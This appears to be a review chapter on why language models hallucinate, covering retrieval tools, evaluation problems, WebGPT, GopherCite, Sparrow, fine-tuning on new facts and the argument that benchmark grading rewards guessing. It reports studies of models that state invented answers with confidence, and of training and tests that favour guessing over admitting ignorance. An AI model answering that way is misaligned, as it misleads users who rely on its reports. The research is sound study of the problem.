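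Multiplying the rows of the table gives a rough rate for each failure among all answers. Poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 7% from Westlaw and 6% from Practical Law. Reasoning errors contributed in about 5%, 20% and 8%, respectively. So Westlaw's tool was no worse than Lexis+ AI at finding documents, and most of the gap between their hallucination rates came from how the model used the documents. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

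The division is approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which extracts the model received. A developer with access to the system can make a more exact division. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes tests of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar in which every model received the same three relevant passages instead of live search results, so any unsupported claim must come from the model or its instructions.

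All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, though the comparison slightly favors them because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The questions were deliberately hard and the tests date from spring 2024, so the rates don't represent ordinary legal research or current products.

### Newer models and the difficulty of measuring them

Later models read better but still make these mistakes. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests models on documents that software generates from a database, so the right answer to every question is known. With about 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered only 88.3% of questions whose answer was in a single document. It also invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist. Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models the same way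 in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* and found that models that were good at reading documents did not necessarily avoid inventing answers when the documents lacked them. Models also invented answers much more often as the documents got longer.

Much stronger models have also continued to rely on memory. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a scientific question-answering contest in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received retrieved text that included irrelevant material, and answered mostly from memory. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on faithfulness to its citations, while a pipeline that checked and corrected its citations scored 0.758. Yet the two frontier models did better than the pipeline on the contest's official measures. Their answers may often have been true but missing from the cited text, like the earlier model's answer "Germany", which leaves readers unable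 to verify them from the citation.

The faithfulness scores in that study came from software, and Roig cites a validation in which scores of this type agreed only moderately with human judgement. Automatic checks can miss unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that these claims were the most common failure in summaries of clinical trials written by language models. It also reports essentially no correlation between unsupported claims and the scores of a classifier meant to detect whether the source supported a summary. Supplying facts from a knowledge graph improved faithfulness in all three models tested.

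Human labels vary too. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of answers that older models wrote from supplied text. The original annotators found unsupported content in 943 of its 2,700 test answers, or 35%, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026). In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled nearly all of the test set and found 1.68 times as many cases. They also describe an earlier relabelling of 408 answers that raised the number of unsupported passages from 86 to 865.

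Measurement errors can also make a system look less faithful than it is. According to *MuninAI* (2026), the claims that an automatic judge marked as unsupported were typically conclusions drawn from several passages together, not inventions. In the same project, a faithfulness comparison at first showed no benefit from the full system. The researchers then noticed that the judge had not seen every passage the system had retrieved, and the benefit appeared once the judge had the complete record.

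Removing unsupported claims from an answer can also remove supported information. Mulakkayala and colleagues took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged, split them into claims, and had a model check each claim against the source. One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the whole claim lost the supported half, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison".

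According to one automatic judge, deletion lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and kept 64% of the text. Rewriting lowered it by 28 points and kept 80%. Judges differed widely on how many rewritten answers still had unsupported content, with one finding it in 65% and another in 98%. The system also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

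## What did human feedback add to models that could search?

The retrieval systems of 2020 and 2021 learned mostly by imitating human replies. In December 2021, researchers began to train search-capable models on people's judgements of the models' own answers. Retrieval and RLHF overlapped for about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had RLHF but no search. The most useful evidence from that year comes from versions of one system that had the same search tool but different training.

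### WebGPT's browser

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary of the question, the current part of the page and its earlier actions, then outputs one command. It can search Bing, click a link, scroll, look for a phrase, go back, or quote a passage, which the software saves as a reference. When it ends the search or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the saved references and writes its answer. A vector index returns its passages all at once, but this model could search again if it opened a page and found nothing useful.

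GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so the researchers built a graphical version of the browser and paid contractors to answer questions with it. The contractors produced about 6,200 demonstrations, each taking around 15 minutes. Most of the questions came from ELI5, the Reddit dataset on which Krishna and colleagues' system had made little use of the documents it retrieved. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations taught the model both to browse and to answer.

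Contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. They did not have to research whether a claim was true, only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it. Unsupported information came first in their list of criteria, followed by whether the answer addressed the question. Training used only their overall verdict. From these verdicts, the reward model learned to give each answer a score *r* such that

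P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))).

A lead of one point means that people should prefer the answer about 73% of the time.

The researchers used the scores in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-only version. In best-of-64 sampling, the imitation-only model answered each question 64 times and the software kept the highest-scoring answer, without changing the weights. The results below are for models with 175 billion weights.

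| Version of WebGPT | Compared with | How often people preferred WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Contractors using the same browser | 56% |
| Best of 64 | Highest-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 | Imitation only | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation only | 58% |

Krishna and colleagues' system had won only 23% of its comparisons with Reddit answers, but WebGPT also had a far larger model and a live search engine. The last two rows isolate the effect of feedback better because those versions started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same browser. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 sampling gave little further benefit.

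Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling did better partly because 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then score what each one found. If so, some of the 68% comes from extra searching. The 58% for reinforcement learning is a cleaner measure of feedback's effect on the model itself. That effect is modest, equivalent to a lead of about 0.32 points on the reward scale. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, so collecting five or six times as many might have achieved as much.

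These rates measure preference. Nakano and colleagues did not measure hallucination on ELI5 directly because contractors had trouble spotting subtle cases. They expected that retrieval had reduced it, citing Shuster and colleagues' results. They reported that the remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

The WebGPT researchers tested the effect of search before training on human comparisons. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 256 TriviaQA questions answered 58.7% correctly from memory and 69.5% when they also gave it the output of the imitation-only WebGPT. On questions that did not overlap with the training data, the score rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. The researchers did not repeat the test with the feedback-trained versions, so there is no matching figure for what feedback added to accuracy.

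### Questions that people get wrong

Several of these projects tested factuality with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the original tests, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model can score well on truth by abstaining. Researchers therefore also report the share of answers that are both true and informative. Because the questions target popular falsehoods, the benchmark is a poor measure of how often models invent details about obscure subjects, as GPT-3 did in its biography of Kyunghyun Cho.

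The best WebGPT model answered 75% of the questions truthfully, and 54% both truthfully and informatively. It beat GPT-3 on both measures. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people, while GPT-3 with its ordinary prompt predicted seven years of bad luck. But WebGPT sometimes relied on unreliable sources, and one of its answers stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

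The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because people graded WebGPT and an automatic metric graded GPT-3. WebGPT also combined search with human feedback, and Nakano and colleagues give no TruthfulQA score for the version trained only by imitation. The result therefore shows that the whole system was more truthful, but not how much search or feedback contributed.

### LaMDA's search tool

Google's LaMDA, a chatbot with up to 137 billion weights, instead drafts a reply, looks up the claims in it, and then revises it (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Its tools are a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system that returns short facts and web snippets. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model first wrote that she had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this claim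 with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

Google used human feedback to train LaMDA without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers checked the model's claims with the same tools it could use and rewrote its replies. Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate their searches and revisions. An earlier stage of fine-tuning used crowdworkers' ratings of quality and safety to filter and rank candidate replies.

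The researchers tested 784 replies to conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made a claim about the world and whether a known source supported the claim. The test therefore came closer to measuring factuality than faithfulness to the retrieved snippet.

| LaMDA, 137 billion weights | Supported, among replies with a claim | Supported, among all replies | Unsupported, among all replies |
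|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| After quality and safety training | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
| After search training | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Before search training, for example, 74.4% of replies made a factual claim (50.5 / 0.679). Claims were supported in 50.5% of all replies and unsupported in 23.9%. Search training hardly changed the share of all replies with an unsupported claim. It mainly added replies with supported claims, raising the share of LaMDA's replies that made factual claims from 74% to about 85%.

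More surprisingly, the quality and safety stage raised the supported share of factual replies by ten percentage points without a search tool. For quality, people rated whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting. Replies that people find sensible may also be true more often, but the experiment didn't test this. Even the final model could give contradictory replies. It correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then told the same user that he had brought back moon rock.

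### GopherCite and its quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite shows the user a quotation with each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged and gives the model long extracts from the results. It can restrict quotations to exact text from the source, which prevents the model from making them up, though the model may still misuse them.

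The researchers first had Gopher write sample answers with quotations and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that raters had approved, so the supervised version had already benefited from human judgement. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that raters had compared, and used it for reinforcement learning and to choose among several answers.

Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The percentages below are for answers that met both conditions. Every version used Google results.

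| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The last row uses the best of 64 answers for Natural Questions and of 16 for ELI5. Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points on each set. With so few questions, a gain that size on one set could be chance, but gains on both are more credible. Choosing among many answers helped much more than reinforcement learning, as it had with WebGPT. It also gave the system more chances to use a good document, because the software cycled through the search results and based each answer on one of them.

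The reward model also let GopherCite abstain, so it could reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported.

Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system gave about 80 good answers and 20 poor ones when it had no threshold on the reward model's score. With the threshold, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 poor ones, so it withheld about 17 good answers to avoid 13 poor ones. The threshold worked better on ELI5, where the system withheld about 11 good answers and 19 poor ones. The reward model's score was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the probability the generator assigned to its own answer. The generator had learned to always answer, and the researchers added the rule for abstaining afterwards.

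### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues warn that support from a source does not make a claim true. They tested a supervised version of GopherCite on TruthfulQA, using preference-based selection to choose the best of 16 answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Gopher without search scored 21.2% on the second measure, so search and selection together brought almost no improvement. GopherCite's answers were true less often than Gopher's (22.4% against 31.0%) but informative more often.

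GopherCite could give answers that were faithful to their sources but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a genuine quotation about the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*.

The requirement to quote made such errors more likely. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there was nothing to quote in support of a true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only part of their brains, because it could quote an article debunking the myth. A quotation can also come from an unreliable page, or from one study that several others failed to reproduce. Some true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, can't be supported by any short quotation.

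WebGPT scored 54% on the same benchmark, perhaps because OpenAI's contractors rated how trustworthy its references were, while GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. This explanation is a guess, because the two projects also used different base models and graded their answers differently.

### Sparrow

DeepMind extended the method to conversation in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow writes a Google query and receives a fragment of up to 500 characters from a result. It uses one fragment per reply and shows it to the user.

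DeepMind had raters choose the best of four candidate replies, two with evidence and two without. These choices trained a reward model to judge the quality of a reply and when evidence was useful. Other raters tried to make the chatbot break one of its 23 rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice, and DeepMind trained a second reward model to detect violations. It used the two reward models for reinforcement learning and to choose the best of eight replies, half of them written with search results.

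The researchers report that when Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, that evidence supported the reply 78% of the time. The versions differed in how often they gave evidence. Multiplying the first two columns below shows how often each version gave a plausible, supported reply across all turns that needed facts.

| Version | Supported, when it gave evidence | Gave evidence when needed | Supported, among all turns needing facts |
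|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, choosing when to search | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow: reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78% | 84% | 66% |

By this calculation, the reward model helped mostly by selecting replies. Using it to choose among eight replies raised Chinchilla, which had been prompted but not fine-tuned, from 49% to 62%. Replacing Chinchilla with the model trained by reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the supervised version did at least as well. The eight replies again drew on several search results, so the effect of selection is hard to separate from the effect of extra retrieval.

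Glaese and colleagues also fact-checked a small set of conversations, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla without search. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's assessable replies true or mostly true. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies fully true, compared with 44% of the baseline's. Sparrow had both search and human feedback while the baseline had neither, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

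Reinforcement learning also appears to have made the model less willing to abstain. In a test for social stereotypes, "I don't know" was the correct answer to some questions because they didn't include enough information. The trained model gave that answer less often than prompted Chinchilla and tended to choose the stereotyped answer instead. Preference training improved the model's cited answers but did not teach it to recognise when it had no basis for an answer.

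### InstructGPT and text already supplied

InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained version of GPT-3, had no search tool, but Ouyang and colleagues tested it on tasks where the user supplied the text, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it. Human labellers marked whether the output contained information missing from the input, so the test measured faithfulness to the supplied text rather than factual accuracy. GPT-3 added information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

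InstructGPT and GPT-3 had the same input, so training had improved how InstructGPT used the information it was given, as it had for the models in *FaithDial*. InstructGPT still added unsupported content in about a fifth of cases.

The whole fall should not be credited to RLHF, because the comparison is between GPT-3 before any post-training and InstructGPT after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Labellers' demonstrations could have produced all of the gain, and reinforcement learning could have undone some of it. Many test prompts also came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Summarising, answering from a supplied text and extracting information made up only about 9% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset, so the reward model was trained mostly on other tasks.

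InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Users still had to ask InstructGPT to abstain, but it followed that instruction better than GPT-3 did. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers.

### How search and feedback helped each other

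Search made human feedback on factual claims more practical. Crowdworkers chatting with Komeili and colleagues' bots had to notice errors for themselves, whereas raters for WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow could compare a claim with a displayed passage. Feedback also helped the systems find answers that made good use of what they had retrieved. But it rewarded evidence that raters found convincing, which creates an incentive to quote selectively. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question.

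The results are consistent with retrieval and feedback complementing each other. WebGPT answered more trivia questions correctly once it could search, before it had been trained on any comparisons. GopherCite gave more answers supported by a quotation after preference training, even though its source of documents had not changed. These gains cannot be added or ranked, because WebGPT's was in correct answers and GopherCite's was in supported ones.

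Comparisons between the systems are weaker still. Their models had 70 to 280 billion weights, compared with about 400 million for the BART models in Facebook's two studies. The systems also had different training data, and their tests ranged from trivia to open conversation. GopherCite's ELI5 test kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, so they were more likely to have an answer that a source could support. Ratings of the same system also varied between studies. The reinforcement-learning version of GopherCite, choosing the best of 16 answers, scored 67% on this test in Menick and colleagues' study and 59% when Glaese and colleagues repeated it.

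To separate the effects of search and human feedback, researchers would need to test one model with neither, with search alone, with feedback alone and with both, using the same questions and judges. None of these projects reported all four results for factual errors, though later experiments came closer.

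## Why do models answer when they do not know?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a search tool, although it had built WebGPT a year earlier. The chatbot could answer only closed-book, from training data that ended in September 2021. Users asked it about newer work anyway, and one medical article reproduced ChatGPT's summary of three studies. In *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations*, Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler (2023) replied that the summary was believable but completely made up, since ChatGPT could not go online and had no record of studies published in 2023. ChatGPT could not summarise the studies because it lacked the documents, but that does not explain why it wrote a summary instead of declining.

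OpenAI (2022) acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training misled the model because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while the example answers reflected what their human writers knew.

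Search could have helped with some of this by giving raters passages to check, as it did with WebGPT. But OpenAI's reasons are mostly about training, and researchers were already familiar with its point about supervised training.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao had made the argument in 2021 in a post called *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate human examples, as in supervised fine-tuning. When the human knows something that the model does not, the model still learns to write with the human's confidence. Gao puts this in terms of the missing information *h*:

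p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*h* | *x*) p(*y* | *x*, *h*).

Here *x* is the model's input and *y* is the reply. The formula has the same form as REALM's average over retrieved documents, but the model has no document, so it must in effect guess *h*. It then writes as if it had looked the answer up.

Suppose a wizard in *Wizard of Wikipedia* reads that a singer was born in 1974 and writes "She was born in 1974". A model without the article might assign equal probability to five years. Its expected training loss is lowest, about 1.6, when it gives each year a probability of 0.2. If it gave half of its probability to "I'm not sure when she was born", each year would get 0.1 and the loss would rise to about 2.3. Training discourages such admissions because wizards seldom wrote them. The trained model states one of the five years without expressing doubt and is right a fifth of the time.

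Gao notes that developers could in theory avoid this by giving the model everything the human knew. Retrieval supplies some of that information, but Gao thought supplying all of it was impractical because so much information goes unstated. If developers leave something out, they can't tell from the model's output.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which The Decoder reported. He imagined a fine-tuning example that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the correct answer, "Solo". The example teaches a model to recall the title if the film appeared in its initial training data, but to produce a title it has not stored if the film did not. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT had stored more facts than they had.

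In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) developed Schulman's argument and wrote that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". He limited the claim to questions that a model has to answer from memory. When the user supplies the text, the model and the human writer have the same source, so imitating the writer does not teach the model to lie.

A reader objected below Goldberg's essay that, in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the version trained only by imitation hallucinated less than the versions trained with RLHF. But OpenAI measured this on tasks with supplied text, so the result does not test Goldberg's claim. Other readers objected that fine-tuning might store the new fact in the weights. Goldberg had allowed for that and considered it harmless. He thought the danger was that the model would generalise from such examples and answer other questions it has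 no knowledge of.

All three writers looked to reinforcement learning for a remedy, because it scores the model's own answers and can penalise a wrong guess. They also saw difficulties:

- Gao warned that a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of becoming better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.
- Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model gave little indication of how much better or more correct one answer was than another. Raters also lacked the information to check some claims, and went by what sounded right.
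- Goldberg noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward, so it first needs some supervised examples of abstention.

### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, using simple questions such as where a town is located. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this measure.

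They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized sets containing different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies closed-book on other questions. The table compares results at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with results after 50 passes. "Reliably known" questions are those the original model answered correctly with every prompt when it chose its most probable words.

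| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions right, best stop → 50 passes | Reliably known questions right, best stop → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the damage came as it learned them. Gekhman and colleagues found that a straight-line formula described the effect well:

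accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*.

Here *k* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If the set is split evenly between known and unknown facts, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown facts, it should score about 36.4%. Stopping training early avoids most of this drop, because the model has learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing the unknown facts from the set also prevents the drop.

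The result fits the imitation argument but is indirect evidence for it. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so they measured how many right answers the model lost, while the imitation argument is about a model that answers when it should abstain.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found another explanation for the lost answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they repeated the experiment with newer models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, reached 93% accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning set, but its accuracy then dropped by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. Its accuracy did not drop this way when they fine-tuned it only on known facts.

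Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on made-up facts to find out why learning new facts causes errors about old ones. Some facts were about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others about places with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do similar harm, since it knew nothing about either. Facts with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while those with random labels did almost none, even when there were a million of them. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways.

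One remedy, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. It reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Accuracy on known facts also fell with ordinary instruction data, by 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and by 1.7 with self-distillation.

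These results weaken Gekhman and colleagues' experiment as evidence of learned guessing. They don't refute the imitation argument itself, because Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. A chatbot that imitates well-informed speakers could still learn to invent answers to questions it could never answer correctly. *FaithDial* provides better evidence for that, because models trained on rewritten replies replied much more often that they could not answer.

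### Can a model predict its own errors?

Training can teach a model to abstain at the right times only if something in the model or the question distinguishes likely errors from likely correct answers. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. The estimates improved when the model could first compare several of its own answers.

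Researchers also trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question before proposing any answer. This worked well on familiar kinds of task and partly carried over to new ones, where the estimates were less reliable. The estimate rose when the prompt contained relevant source material, as it should. A chatbot with search could therefore use it to judge whether the search had helped.

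Mielke and colleagues had found with BlenderBot that such a signal does not by itself change what a chatbot writes. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported that the model could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user slightly rephrased the question. ChatGPT's claims not to know were therefore a poor guide to what it had stored.

Post-training can also make a model's confidence a less accurate signal of whether its answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were right, but afterwards they matched less well. The paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offers a theory of why initial training produces false statements and why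 later training fails to remove them.

### Birthdays and initial training

The theory starts by distinguishing facts that follow a pattern from facts that don't. A model can learn spelling from examples because the same rules keep applying, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

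To prove that such errors follow from the training objective, they turn the language model into a classifier that labels plausible statements as valid or false. If there are |*E*| possible false statements, the classifier accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. They imagine testing it on an equal mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and false ones picked at random. The model's own error rate then satisfies

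err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and the share of real text those statements make up. Ordinary training tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

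The bound follows from the two kinds of error the classifier can make. If it wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model must give about 10% of its probability to rejected statements as a group. Each valid statement in that group has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so if there are few valid statements, nearly all of that 10% falls on false ones. If the classifier wrongly accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model sometimes generates it.

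For each person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the classifier can do little better than chance, with an error rate near 50%, and the bound implies that nearly every date the model produces for that person is wrong. To estimate how often such a person comes up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts seen exactly once is an estimate of the share that is missing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people who appear in it only once, then about 20% of further statements drawn in the same way will concern people who do not appear in it at all.

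The full bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise it by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from initial training should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The correction terms make that slightly too strong. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%. With a million, it is only about 8%, although the true rate may well be higher.

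The theory defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so it concerns factuality. It assumes error-free training text, which may include statements such as "I don't know". Cleaning the data or adding some admissions of ignorance would therefore not be enough to eliminate hallucinations. The theory also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would get a higher error rate, and those who ask about capital cities a much lower one.

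None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text badly. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable because for any list of models, one can define a set of correct answers such that every model gets at least one wrong. But they define any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, even abstaining. Their argument also doesn't show how often people would ask the questions that a model gets wrong.

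### Why guessing gets a better grade

Post-training should move a model away from its initial habits and towards abstaining when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better choice whenever some answer has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

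Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of their paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini still has slightly higher accuracy.

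They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. If the developer wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At exactly 75% confidence the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the model gains nothing by answering. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this case as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure.

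The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Goldberg had suggested similar scores for reinforcement learning two years earlier, and exams for people have long used such penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. A separate hallucination test would have less influence, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

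Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule in the question, it improved every model's score at every penalty level. When that rule set no penalty, the model used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a model passes such checks if it makes the same mistake every time.

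Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The instructions had made the penalty clear, so the grading of that test cannot explain the excess guessing. The models may have learned to guess too often in earlier training, or they may have overestimated their own accuracy.

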